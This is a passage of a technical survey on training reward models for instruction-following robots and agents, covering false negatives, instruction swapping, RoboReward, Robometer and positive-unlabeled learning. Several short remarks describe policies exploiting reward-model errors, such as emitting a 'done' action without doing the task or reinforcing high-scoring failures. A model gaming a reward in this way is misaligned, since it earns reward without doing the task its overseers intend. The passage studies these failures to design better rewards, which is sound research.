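The test environment was a 5-by-5 grid of colored shapes with 990 possible instructions, such as putting a red circle above a blue square. The best setting, $\rho = 25\%$, gave a success rate of 99.5%, compared with 99.9% for an agent with access to the true reward and an extra training task. With larger values of $\rho$, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance started to decline after 100 to 200 million of the 500 million training steps. In preliminary experiments without the filter, the reward model did not learn properly.

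Discarding three quarters of the negatives seems extreme, but a likely reason is that each of AGILE's negatives is a single moment rather than a whole attempt. If an agent finishes in 7 moves and stays put for the rest of a 30-step episode, 77% of its images show a completed task.

The next table shows the tradeoff under the assumption that the reward model ranks every success above every failure.

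| Share of successes in the buffer | Score of a success, no filter | Score, keeping 75% | Score, keeping 25% | Failures lost, keeping 75% | Failures lost, keeping 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 17% | 72% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 | none | 50% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.63 | none | none |

Keeping 75% preserves most of the failures early on but barely protects against mislabeled successes once the agent is good. Keeping 25% discards many useful failures at first but still offers some protection at the end. This fits the learning curves, which rise faster at first and decline later when $\rho$ is larger. It also suggests that $\rho$ should fall as the agent improves, although Bahdanau and colleagues kept it fixed and recommend tuning it for each task.

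The failures the filter discards are also the most useful ones. They score highest because they are near misses, such as a red circle one square too far from the blue one, or because they exploit errors in the reward model. Discarding them leaves those mistakes uncorrected, so the filter removes part of the protection that came from using the agent's attempts as negatives.

Bahdanau and colleagues compared the reward model's rewards with the true outcomes during training. Missed rewards for successes always stayed below 3%. Rewards for failures were far more common, at 20–50% in the first 20 million steps, and rose again later when $\rho$ was too large. This is surprising because the formula predicts lower scores for successes, not higher scores for failures. Perhaps once the agent was good, the negatives contained too few failures to keep the scores for failures low.

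### Removing successes with an oracle

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) isolates the effect of false negatives better than AGILE, whose filter also removes failures. It uses BabyAI's grid-world tasks. In GoToLocal, the agent has to go to an object of a given color and type. PickupLoc's instructions also include the object's location, and PutNextLocal requires moving one object next to another. The discriminator takes the instruction and the whole attempt as input, and the agent receives the reward $-\log(1-D)$ at the end.

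Oracle Filtering, a diagnostic method, uses the simulator's true reward to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's negative examples. The agent never receives the true reward, so any improvement must come from the discriminator's cleaner training data.

The table shows success rates for two sizes of demonstration set. The full set has as many demonstrations as plain imitation needs to exceed 99% success, from 125,000 for GoToLocal to 354,000 for PickupLoc. The last row shows the method Żołna and colleagues propose for when no oracle is available.

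| Method | GoToLocal, 1/64 | GoToLocal, full | PickupLoc, 1/64 | PickupLoc, full | PutNextLocal, 1/64 | PutNextLocal, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 67.3% | 99.9% | 65.2% | 100.0% | 26.8% | 99.9% |
| GAIL, all attempts negative | 52.3% | 98.7% | 60.4% | 98.2% | 26.9% | 94.9% |
| GAIL with Oracle Filtering | 99.5% | 99.7% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 66.7% | 97.4% |
| Fake Conditioning and Done Detector | 98.9% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 99.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

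On GoToLocal with about 2,000 demonstrations, removing the false negatives raised the success rate from 52.3% to 99.5%. With the full set, the difference was only one percentage point. The ideal score $1/(1+s)$ doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, so it can't explain this pattern, but memorization can, since a small set is easier to memorize. Żołna and colleagues similarly propose that when the agent's successes look like the expert's, the discriminator can reduce its loss only by learning quirks of the demonstrations that are unrelated to the task.

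The problem isn't specific to language. When the only instruction was to go to a red ball, GAIL succeeded 78.5% of the time with the smallest set of demonstrations. Oracle Filtering raised that to 99.7%.

PutNextLocal is an exception. With few demonstrations, the oracle raised success only to 66.7%, while the proposed method reached 98.2%, so false negatives can't have been the only obstacle. The discriminator may also have needed examples that train it to use the instruction, and the proposed method supplies them.

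### Changing the instruction instead

Fake Conditioning replaces an attempt's instruction with a random one from the pool and labels the attempt a negative for that new instruction. For example, if the agent was told to go to the yellow key and did so, the attempt becomes a negative for "go to the red ball". The method doesn't require knowing whether the original attempt succeeded. The new label is usually correct, although an attempt may also satisfy the substitute instruction.

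Successful attempts no longer appear as negatives for their commanded instructions, so their ideal score returns to about 1, however good the agent is. But failed attempts are also no longer used as negatives for their commanded instructions, which removes hard negatives such as putting the tape in the bowl instead of the container.

Swapped instructions can also be too easy to spot. The commanded instruction always refers to objects in the room, but a random one may mention a green key when there isn't one. The discriminator can then classify the pair as negative from the first image, without checking what the agent did. If this is true of 90% of the swapped pairs, a discriminator that only checks whether the object is present would give a score of $1/(1+0.1) = 0.91$ to every attempt at a real command, even if the agent did nothing. It would have a low loss but provide no useful reward.

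The Done Detector addresses this weakness with a second discriminator. Its positives are complete demonstrations, and its negatives are the same demonstrations cut off before the end, paired with their original instructions. The room and the instruction are the same in both cases, so the discriminator can't use them to tell positives from negatives. The agent's reward is the average of the two discriminators' rewards. The second discriminator can still use a shortcut, because every complete demonstration ends with a special "done" action that it can see. An agent could produce this action without doing the task.

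*Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) applies a similar idea to real failures. It pairs successful and failed attempts that began in the same conditions, so the model learns which actions cause failure, not just how the starting scenes differ.

Żołna and colleagues tested several combinations. The table shows success rates with 1/64 of the demonstrations. "Agent swaps" use the agent's attempts for the swapped pairs, and "expert swaps" use the demonstrations.

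| Discriminators | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent swaps | 90.3% | 89.5% | 91.4% |
| Agent swaps and Done Detector | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Agent swaps and Blank Conditioning | 64.2% | 85.3% | 59.4% |
| Expert swaps | 89.0% | 72.5% | 91.0% |
| Expert swaps and Done Detector | 99.4% | 93.1% | 96.9% |

Blank Conditioning adds a discriminator that distinguishes the agent's attempts from demonstrations without seeing any instruction. This reintroduces false negatives, meaning successful attempts labeled as negatives, but only in half of the reward. On PutNextLocal, success fell from 91.4% to 59.4%. With eight times as many demonstrations, this drop almost disappeared, which is again consistent with memorization.

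Expert swaps have a different weakness, because the discriminator never sees the agent's attempts. They reached only 53.1% on their own on PutNextLocal with the full set of demonstrations, much worse than ordinary GAIL. Żołna and colleagues suspect that the agent exploited the discriminator's errors. Adding the Done Detector raised the result to 99.6%.

The method's success also depended on letting the agent end its own episodes with the "done" action. Without this, the success rate on PutNextLocal with 1/8 of the demonstrations dropped from 99.6% to 15.9%.

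### Tests beyond grid worlds

AGILE and Fake Conditioning both use small grid worlds with artificial instructions. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) is the closest later test on robots. Its discriminator compares steps from successful and failed episodes, and the policy receives a clipped version of $\log D - \log(1-D)$ in addition to the usual reward for success. The method labels each episode by its true outcome, so successful episodes serve as positives and never as negatives.

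Tsao and colleagues compared their method with a version of GAIL that also received the true reward. That version used the successes from the initial policy's first episodes as positives and every later attempt as a negative. On 16 simulated tasks from LIBERO, their method learned faster or ended with a higher success rate. On three kitchen tasks from RoboCasa, it reached about 90% success, while the alternatives did not improve the policy.

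This comparison probably overstates the harm from false negatives. The LIBERO experiments collected only 20 initial episodes per task, and on four of the 16 tasks the starting policy succeeded at most 3% of the time. On those tasks, the GAIL version would often have had no successful episode to learn from. Tsao and colleagues' method kept gaining positives during training, so the two methods differed in more than their negatives.

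In a separate, more direct test of the negatives, Tsao and colleagues replaced a share of the failed episodes among them with successful ones on one simulated task. The larger this share, the more slowly the policy improved.

However, standard GAIL did just as well as their method on the same task when training began from scratch with 200 demonstrations. The two results are compatible because successes were among the negatives from the start in the first experiment, but appeared there only after the policy had begun to succeed in the second. Tsao and colleagues also suggest that the task was simple enough for a few examples to show what success looks like. So false negatives are not always harmful, and late ones may matter little when the demonstrations are good enough.

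These discriminators learned one task at a time and did not take instructions as input. The closest large-scale evidence for reward models that do comes from Lee and colleagues. Their RoboReward data combines swapped instructions with shortened videos, much like Fake Conditioning and the Done Detector. Removing only the shortened videos raised the smaller model's average error from 0.845 to 1.075 on the five-point scale. On the part of the benchmark that contains real policy attempts, though, the error was 0.806 with both kinds of constructed negative and 0.797 with neither. The constructed negatives helped the model handle more robots and scenes, but did not help it score these real attempts.

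Liang and colleagues found a related weakness in RoboReward when they used it to train a robot. It often gave the maximum score for handling the wrong object. A fixed reward model like this is never trained to treat the policy's new successes as failures, but it also can't learn from the policy's new failures.

The extreme case is an agent as good as the expert, which can happen with language models. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a critic to distinguish expert answers from a model's answers. When the two are equally good, the critic can only guess, which makes the reward noisy. They therefore show the critic both answers and let it declare a tie, which earns the model a reward of 0.6. On a set of mathematics problems, the tie option raised accuracy from 38.6% to 41.3%. The reported uncertainty is about two points, so the gain may be partly due to chance.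 But after 150 training steps, around 70% of the critic's outputs were ties, which suggests that forcing it to choose would often have produced an arbitrary label.

### Discard, swap or relabel

If an attempt seems to have succeeded at its commanded instruction, a system can leave it among the negatives, discard it, swap its instruction, or label it as a positive. The table gives the ideal score for the attempt and its commanded instruction under each option, assuming that the system treats all similar attempts the same way.

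| Treatment | If the attempt succeeded | If it actually failed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it as a negative | $1/(1+s)$ | 0 |
| Discard it | 1 | not trained directly |
| Swap its instruction | 1 | not trained directly |
| Label it as a positive | 1 | 1 |

When a suspected success is real, all three changes restore the score. They differ when the attempt actually failed. Discarding it loses a negative, and the score then depends on how the model generalizes from other examples. Swapping also loses that negative but adds a new negative pair, and it doesn't require the system to detect successes. Labeling the failure as a positive trains the model to reward it.

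That last error is especially serious because the policy trains on the scores, so it will produce more of any kind of failure that earns a high reward. It has no such incentive to repeat successes that score too low. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) also states that wrongly negative rewards do less harm than wrongly positive ones. Its method discards a negative reward when the policy's estimated future reward is higher than it could be if the negative reward were correct. This check can catch errors that a filter based on the reward model's own score would miss.

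The hardest attempts for a reward model to classify are those it scores highest, which include both new successes and new kinds of failure that it wrongly scores as successes. AGILE discards them all. Singh and colleagues instead show the highest-scoring image to a person at regular intervals and add it to the positives if it shows a success.

On a real robot arm, they made between 25 and 75 such queries per task. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

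| Task | VICE alone | VICE with queries |
|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 60% | 100% |

Singh and colleagues did not remove the confirmed successes from the negatives, so the same image could be labeled both positive and negative. Adding the successes to the positives still helps, because the positives then look more like the agent's own successes. In the bowl example, this would raise the score for tape on the left side. The added examples would also make it harder for the discriminator to separate the two classes by memorizing the original ones.

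A person's answers made relabeling safe here, but an automatic judge may not be accurate enough. *VLAW* (2026) fine-tuned a VLM to decide whether robot attempts had succeeded and found that its yes-or-no answers included too many false positives. Accepting an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced false positives in a sample of 40 attempts. A strict threshold also rejects some real successes, so rejected attempts should not automatically become negatives. A system could label confident successes as positives, discard doubtful cases, and keep clear failures as negatives for their commanded instructions. This would preserve more of the useful negatives than swapping every instruction, but none of these experiments compares it with the other treatments.

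## Negatives made by swapping instructions

Fake Conditioning swaps instructions to keep successes out of the negatives, but the resulting label is correct only if the attempt fails its new instruction. Attempts usually fail the new instruction when the instruction pool holds commands for clearly separate tasks. Hindsight captions fill the pool with descriptions of whatever the agent happened to do, and many of these are true of several attempts.

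### How often a swap is false

Suppose the pool has $m$ different instructions and an attempt satisfies $k$ of them. One of the $k$ is its recorded instruction, so a swap draws from the other $m-1$, of which $k-1$ are also true. If every substitute is equally likely, the chance of a false negative is

$$\frac{k-1}{m-1}.$$

In the running example, $\tau_3$ succeeded and keeps its instruction $g_1$, "put the green container in the bowl". If the captioner returns $g_2$ for $\tau_1$ and $g_4$ for $\tau_2$, the pool is $\{g_1, g_2, g_4\}$. If it instead returns the generic $g_3$, "put something in the bowl", for $\tau_1$, the pool is $\{g_1, g_3, g_4\}$.

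| Attempt | True instructions, pool with $g_2$ | Chance of a false negative | True instructions, pool with $g_3$ | Chance of a false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\tau_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\tau_3$ | 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| All swaps | | 1 of 6 | | 2 of 6 |

The false negative in the first pool is $\tau_3$ paired with "move the green container". The generic caption adds a second, $\tau_3$ paired with "put something in the bowl". Checking captions for errors would not have prevented the second one, because the caption correctly describes its own $\tau_1$.

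The count also makes swapping look slightly better than it is, because two of the six swaps, $g_1$ with $\tau_1$ and with $\tau_2$, only repeat failures the system had already recorded. Of the four new pairs, one is a false negative with the specific caption and two are false negatives with the generic one.

The share of false negatives depends heavily on the size and variety of the instruction pool. If an attempt satisfies 5 of 10,000 instructions from many different laboratories, including the one it is labeled with, 0.04% of its swaps are false negatives. If it satisfies 5 of 20 instructions about the objects on one table, 21% are. A robot that relabels its own attempts has a small, narrow pool like the second one. Borrowing instructions from other scenes would reduce false negatives, but many of the negatives would be too easy.

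False negatives do not affect all instructions equally. Suppose every attempt contributes one positive pair and one swapped negative, and each substitute comes up as often as it appears among the captions. Let $q$ be the share of attempts captioned with $g$, and $u$ the share that satisfy $g$ but have another caption. Positives for $g$ appear with frequency $q$. An attempt in the share $u$ draws $g$ as its substitute with a probability of about $q$ when the pool is large, so false negatives appear with frequency $uq$. If the model can't tell the captioned successes from the others, their ideal score is

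$$D = \frac{q}{q + uq} = \frac{1}{1+u}.$$

With one swapped negative for every positive, successes at an instruction such as "put the tape in the bowl", which is true of 5 attempts in 100, score at least 0.95. "Move something" may be true of 90 attempts but the caption of only 10, so the other 80 can be wrongly labeled as negatives for it. Its successes then score 0.56, or 0.29 with three swapped negatives for every positive.

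Leaving generic captions out of the swaps would not solve this on its own, because the model would then have no negatives for them.

### Why other instructions in the pool are true

Generic captions do the most damage per caption, but specific captions can also clash with one another.

Some swapped instructions are paraphrases of the originals. If one attempt is captioned "put the tape in the bowl" and another "place the tape inside the bowl", a program that compares the text will treat them as different instructions. Swapping them teaches the reward model that the same behavior satisfies one wording and fails the other.

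Many models already make this mistake. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot video fixed, reworded the instruction, and counted how often a model gave the same video a failing score under one wording and a passing score under another. When the rewording described the goal instead of the action, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory scores for 61% of videos and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 16%. The two RoboReward models, which Lee and colleagues trained on robot videos with scores, did so for 9% and 11%. Some of this advantage may come from familiarity, since the test videos come from RoboReward's own benchmark. Still, training on altered instructions evidently need not make a model sensitive to wording, at least when the alterations change the meaning.

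One instruction can also entail another, meaning that carrying out the first always carries out the second. "Put the green container in the bowl" entails "move the green container" if the container started outside the bowl. Steps within a task are often related this way. For example, a robot can't grasp a cube without reaching it.

The hardest cause of false negatives to detect is an incidental achievement. In Xu and colleagues' microwave task, the robot kept bumping a mug. An attempt that closes the microwave and pushes the mug aside also satisfies "move the mug", although neither instruction entails the other. The wording of the instructions doesn't reveal the problem, and a captioner that returns one instruction will probably leave out the mug. An instruction that describes only a final state, such as having the bowl on the table, may even be satisfied before the robot moves.

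### Writing instructions that the attempt fails

A system can avoid drawing substitutes at random by writing them for the particular video. Lee and colleagues did this for RoboReward, in the procedure they call "inverse-HER". They began with successful demonstrations from many robots, and added policy attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots on tasks of their own choosing. For each successful demonstration, the procedure works as follows:

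1. GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second and the original instruction. It describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. The same model plans a different way for the video to fall short at each score from 1 to 4.
3. Qwen3, a small language model, writes one command for each score, starting with the lowest. Each command may refer only to visible objects and must not follow from the original instruction.
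4. GPT-5 mini checks the commands and scores against the video. If they are inconsistent, the system generates a new set.

The scores describe the final state. A score of 1 means no relevant change, 2 means a small change, and 3 means good progress with a major requirement or several requirements unmet. A score of 4 means only a minor requirement is unmet, and 5 means the task is complete. If a robot has put a pepper in a pot, the instruction "place pepper in the shelf" gets partial credit because the robot moved the right object, while "clean the pot on the stove" gets none.

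These rules address several causes of false negatives. Neither $g_3$ nor $g_4$ could become a negative for $\tau_3$, because both follow from $g_1$. The planning prompt also excludes goals that the starting scene already satisfies. Graded labels help too, because marking a borderline case 4 when it should be a 5 is a smaller error than marking a success as a complete failure.

However, the same model plans and checks the commands, so it may accept its own misreading of the video. In Ding's work with web agents, using a different model as the second judge roughly halved the errors, which suggests that checking the commands with a different model would help here too.

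The checking prompt may also remove some of the most useful negatives. Its rubric gives a score of 1 when the robot handled the wrong object, but the prompt also requires the model to reject a pair if the main object in the instruction doesn't match the object in the video. A model that followed this rule strictly would discard $(\tau_1, g_1)$, in which the robot handled the tape and the instruction names the container. The planning rules add to the problem by requiring commands with scores of 3 and 4 to keep the original object.

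This could help explain a weakness that appears in several tests. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot was supposed to put an onion in a big pot, but it left the onion on the table and put an egg on the pot. The correct score was 1, but the smaller RoboReward model gave it 4 and the larger one gave it 5. The untrained versions of both models also gave it 5, so RoboReward's training neither caused the error nor removed it.

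### What RoboReward's scores show

For the test set, a person checked every example and discarded those with unjustified scores. The remaining 2,831 examples form RoboRewardBench. The check makes the labels more reliable, but the person saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it, which could have influenced the decision. Discarding disputed examples also leaves the test with fewer ambiguous cases than a robot would produce.

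The larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.665 on the five-point scale, the lowest of the 22 models that Lee and colleagues tested. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, well ahead of the larger GPT-5 at 0.811. GPT-5 mini's role in making the labels may have helped it, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it also beat GPT-5 on the RoboArena examples, which human evaluators scored.

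When Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model without some of its constructed negatives, they found that the altered instructions had improved it more than the shortened videos had. None of these tests removed the checking step, so they don't show how much the cleaner labels helped.

Lee and colleagues ran a more practical test of whether a robot can learn from the scores. They trained a real robot arm on two tasks with three sources of reward, then tested each policy in 20 trials.

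| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The person's yes-or-no judgments still produced better policies than RoboReward's graded scores. The difference on the drawer task is only two successes in 20 trials, but RoboReward's improvement over the starting policy is much too large to be due to chance in the evaluation.

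The general-purpose models in that comparison date from 2025, and newer ones do better. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.400 for its own Flora-Rewarder, a reward model trained on robot data with human labels. Flora-Rewarder's advantage over GPT-6 Astra came from partly completed tasks. Other recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol (0.780) and Claude Opus 5 (0.882), had higher errors than RoboReward's published 0.665. Specialized training therefore still helps, even as general-purpose models improve.

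Small differences between papers mean little, because results depend partly on how researchers run the test. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports an error of 1.11 for the larger RoboReward model on the same benchmark, and 0.72 after combining repeated evaluations with its own scoring method.

### Setting progress to zero for another task

Robometer, by Liang and colleagues, uses random swaps on a much larger scale, with more than a million recorded attempts. During training, the model receives two attempts with different instructions, along with one of those instructions chosen at random. It learns to prefer the attempt that matches the instruction and to predict zero progress in every frame of the other. In half of these pairs, both attempts come from the same dataset, so the model can't always identify the right attempt by recognizing the robot or the room.

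The only stated condition is that the two instructions differ, which doesn't guarantee that the recorded attempt fails at the swapped-in instruction. About a fifth of Robometer's training data comes from AgiBot World, a collection of long household tasks. Each recording appears both as a whole, with an instruction such as "put all the oranges in the basket", and as short clips of its steps, with instructions such as "pick orange". If the sampler pairs the whole recording with "pick orange", the target is zero throughout, even just after the robot has picked up an orange.

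Whether this counts as a false negative depends on the success rule. At the end of the long recording, the oranges are in the basket and the robot may be holding nothing, so a rule based only on the final state could count "pick orange" as unsatisfied. But Robometer predicts progress frame by frame, so at least the zeros in the middle are wrong.

The reverse pairing is also doubtful. A clip in which the robot picks up one orange shows some progress toward putting all the oranges in the basket, but its target is zero progress. RoboReward's rubric would probably give partial credit here. Robometer's training mix includes the RoboReward data, so it contains two conventions for similar pairs, one that gives partial credit for overlap and one that assigns zero progress to any clip of a different task.

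The comparison between the two attempts requires weaker evidence than the zero target. Given "pick orange", preferring the short clip to the long recording is reasonable even if both satisfy the instruction, because the clip contains little else. The model can learn this preference without learning that the long recording is a failure. A system could therefore keep doubtful swaps for comparison while leaving out their progress targets.

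Wrong zeros are probably rare in such a varied collection, and the swaps help overall. Liang and colleagues trained a version of the model without swaps and tested how well it ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. On robots and scenes outside the training data, the correlation between its ranking and the correct order fell from 0.643 to 0.560. It fell further, to 0.480, when they removed reversed videos, which teach the model that a robot can undo its progress.

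Swapping instructions gives the model examples of the wrong task but not of the right task going wrong, which reversed videos can provide. In tests of preferences on new robots and scenes, Robometer chose the correct attempt 97.6% of the time when the two attempts were at different tasks, but only 82.5% of the time when they differed in quality. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) tested whether reward models detect lost progress on a task, and none did so reliably. RoboReward, whose training data contains no reversed videos, left its score unchanged on about three quarters of the transitions.

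Liang and colleagues also compared the two models as reward sources for a real robot. On a task that involved moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. They attribute the gap largely to RoboReward giving top scores when the robot handled the wrong object, which ended episodes early and reinforced the mistake.

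This doesn't show that random swaps are better than carefully written instructions, because Robometer also had over twenty times as much training data and gave rewards throughout the attempt, whereas RoboReward was designed to score only the end. In a fairer comparison, a version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data had an error of 0.75 on RoboRewardBench, compared with 0.85 for the RoboReward model of the same size. That version was also trained on comparisons and reversed videos, so the swaps may account for only part of the difference.

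### Checking a swap before using it

The easiest check compares the text of the two instructions and discards substitutes that are too similar to the recorded one. A designer can also discard very dissimilar substitutes, which make easy negatives, and keep only the moderately similar ones. However, the most useful negatives are often worded almost the same as the recorded instruction, so this check can discard them.

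The next table shows this for the six swaps in the pool $\{g_1, g_2, g_4\}$. Word overlap is the number of words two instructions share, divided by the number of distinct words across both.

| Attempt and recorded instruction | Substitute | Correct label | Word overlap | Does the recorded instruction entail the substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_1$, "put the tape in the bowl" | $g_1$, "put the green container in the bowl" | negative | 0.57 | no |
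| $\tau_1$ | $g_4$, "move the green container" | negative | 0.13 | no |
| $\tau_2$, "move the green container" | $g_1$ | negative | 0.43 | no |
| $\tau_2$ | $g_2$, "put the tape in the bowl" | negative | 0.13 | no |
| $\tau_3$, "put the green container in the bowl" | $g_2$ | negative | 0.57 | no |
| $\tau_3$ | $g_4$ | **positive** | 0.43 | yes |

A cutoff strict enough to remove the one false negative also removes three correct negatives. The two negatives that remain share only the word "the" with the recorded instruction. A learned measure of similarity would recognize synonyms, but it would also remove correct negatives, because two instructions can be about nearly the same thing without both being true of the same attempt.

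An entailment check would remove only the false negative here. A language model can check whether any attempt that satisfies the recorded instruction must also satisfy the substitute. This works best when captions are specific. If $\tau_1$ puts the tape in the bowl but has the caption "put something in the bowl", and another attempt contributes "put the tape in the bowl", the recorded instruction doesn't entail the substitute. The check therefore keeps the pair as a negative, even though $\tau_1$ satisfies both instructions. To avoid such false negatives, the system would also have to discard substitutes that are stricter versions of the recorded instruction, which would remove many good hard negatives too.

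Language models also make mistakes when comparing instructions. To check that their reworded instructions kept the original meaning, Jeung and colleagues asked three models to look for differences and discarded a rewording if any of them found one. In a sample of 210 rewordings, this check caught 24 of the 25 that people had flagged as different. It also flagged 17 that people considered equivalent.

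Those extra rejections did little harm in a test of paraphrases, but they could create mislabeled negatives when swapping instructions. If a system used all 41 flagged rewordings as negatives, 17 of them (41%) would have the same meaning as the original, according to people. It would be safer to accept a substitute only when all three models classify its meaning as different. Ordinary swaps would have a much lower error rate, because most of them aren't attempted paraphrases.

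Only a check that uses the attempt can catch incidental achievements. The simplest version shows a VLM the video and the substitute instruction, and discards the pair if the model judges that the attempt fulfilled the instruction. Suppose 200 of 1,000 swaps are false negatives and the model correctly classifies 77% of both successes and failures, in line with the best balanced accuracy in Navasardyan and colleagues' test. The check then removes 154 of the false negatives, so their share falls from 20% to about 7%. But it also removes 184 of the 800 correct negatives, and as with AGILE's filter, many of these are likely to be near misses.

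The instruction can mislead the judge. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot's progress at "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a program that gave higher rewards when more pixels changed between frames, so the program rewarded movement regardless of the task. A judge that assumes success in this way would discard a valid negative.

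Their remedy separates describing the video from judging it. A VLM first lists the objects in the scene and in the instruction, without indicating which ones matter. It then describes the attempt using this list but without seeing the instruction. In a separate step, the model states what success would look like and scores the description against it. With GPT-6 Astra, this method outperformed all seven other reward models and prompting methods that Memmel and colleagues tested on RoboRewardBench and two other benchmarks.

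The method also suits swapping because watching the video, the step that takes the most work, could be done just once. If the object list covers everything mentioned in the pool, the same description can be checked against many substitutes. The description must then include side effects, such as the mug the robot pushed aside, as well as the main action.

Hiding the instruction doesn't prevent every error. Lee and colleagues asked Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 simply to describe some of the videos it had scored wrongly. In one, the robot never opened the drawer, but the model described the robot gripping the handle and pulling. In another, the drawer did open, but the description ended with the robot about to grasp the handle. The first error would lead to discarding a correct negative for "open the drawer", and the second to keeping a false one.

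Lee and colleagues also consider their procedure too slow to run at scale during reinforcement learning, so they use it beforehand to build a fixed training set. A reward model trained on fresh hindsight captions, however, needs new negatives throughout training. One way to save time would be to run the entailment check on every swap but the video check only on substitutes that mention objects in the scene, since an attempt can't satisfy an instruction about a mug that isn't there.

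## Training with negatives that may be mislabeled

Checking every swapped instruction takes time and still lets some false negatives through. A system can instead leave the doubtful pairs unlabeled and correct the loss for the share that are probably successes. This is positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, which trains a classifier on known positives and an unlabeled mix of positives and negatives.

*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. A patient with no diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes. Hindsight captions are incomplete in the same way, because a robot may have done things that no caption mentions.

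### Estimating the loss on failures without labeled failures

Let $P$ be the known positive pairs and $U$ the unlabeled pairs, and suppose that a share $\pi$ of $U$ are successes. (Here $\pi$ is a number, not the policy.) Write $\ell^+ = -\log D(\tau,g)$ for the loss when a pair's label is positive and $\ell^- = -\log(1-D(\tau,g))$ for the loss when it is negative. With a set $N$ of true failures, training would minimize

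$$\pi\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^+] + (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_N[\ell^-].$$

Nobody has labeled $N$. But $U$ is a mixture of successes and failures, so if the known positives are typical successes,

$$\mathbb{E}_U[\ell^-] = \pi\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^-] + (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_N[\ell^-].$$

Rearranging gives the missing term, $(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_N[\ell^-] = \mathbb{E}_U[\ell^-] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^-]$. The loss therefore penalizes high scores on all the unlabeled pairs, then subtracts the part of the penalty expected from the hidden successes.

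For a pair that appears with frequency $p$ among the positives and $u$ among the unlabeled pairs, the ideal score is now $\pi p/u$. If no failure looks like that pair, then $u = \pi p$ and the score is 1. Treating the same unlabeled pairs as negatives would make its ideal score $1/(1+\pi)$.

With a finite dataset, the subtraction can go wrong. The loss on failures can't be negative, but its estimate can, if the network memorizes the known positives and scores them near 1 while scoring everything else near 0. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, therefore stop the estimate at zero:

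$$\pi\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^+] + \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_U[\ell^-] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^-]\big).$$

Suppose two of five unlabeled pairs are hidden successes, so $\pi = 0.4$. The table compares a model that recognizes them with one that has memorized the known positives.

| | Recognizes successes | Memorizes known positives |
|---|---|---|
| Score of known positives | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Score of the two hidden successes | 0.8 | 0.1 |
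| Score of the three failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $\pi\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^+]$ | 0.089 | 0.004 |
| $\mathbb{E}_U[\ell^-]$ | 0.707 | 0.105 |
| $\pi\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^-]$ | 0.644 | 1.842 |
| Estimated loss on failures | 0.063 | −1.737 |
| Total without the maximum | 0.152 | −1.733 |
| Total with the maximum | 0.152 | 0.004 |

For the first model, the estimate of 0.063 equals the three failures' contribution. Without the maximum, the second model could lower its loss indefinitely by pushing the known positives closer to 1. The maximum prevents this, but the memorizing model still has the lower loss. In practice, Kiryo and colleagues also reverse the training step when the estimate falls too far below zero. The reversed step lowers the scores of the known positives and raises those of the unlabeled pairs.

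The tests used four standard classification datasets with 1,000 known positives each. Neural networks trained without the maximum overfitted badly on all four, and the maximum fixed this. On three of the datasets, the corrected method also beat ordinary training with the same positives and a few hundred labeled negatives.

### Treating an agent's attempts as unlabeled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, applied this positive-unlabeled (PU) loss to reward learning. They kept GAIL's demonstrations as positives but treated the agent's experience as unlabeled rather than negative, because some of it shows success. AGILE discards its highest-scoring negatives, whereas the PU loss keeps every example and corrects the average.

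They tested the idea on a simulated walking robot and on a simulated arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack a red block on a blue one. The discriminator received single camera images and no instructions. All methods did well at walking. On lifting, the PU version learned faster than GAIL and came close to the expert. On stacking, it fell short of the expert but did much better than GAIL, whose discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The GAIL baseline already used heavy data augmentation and failed at lifting without it.

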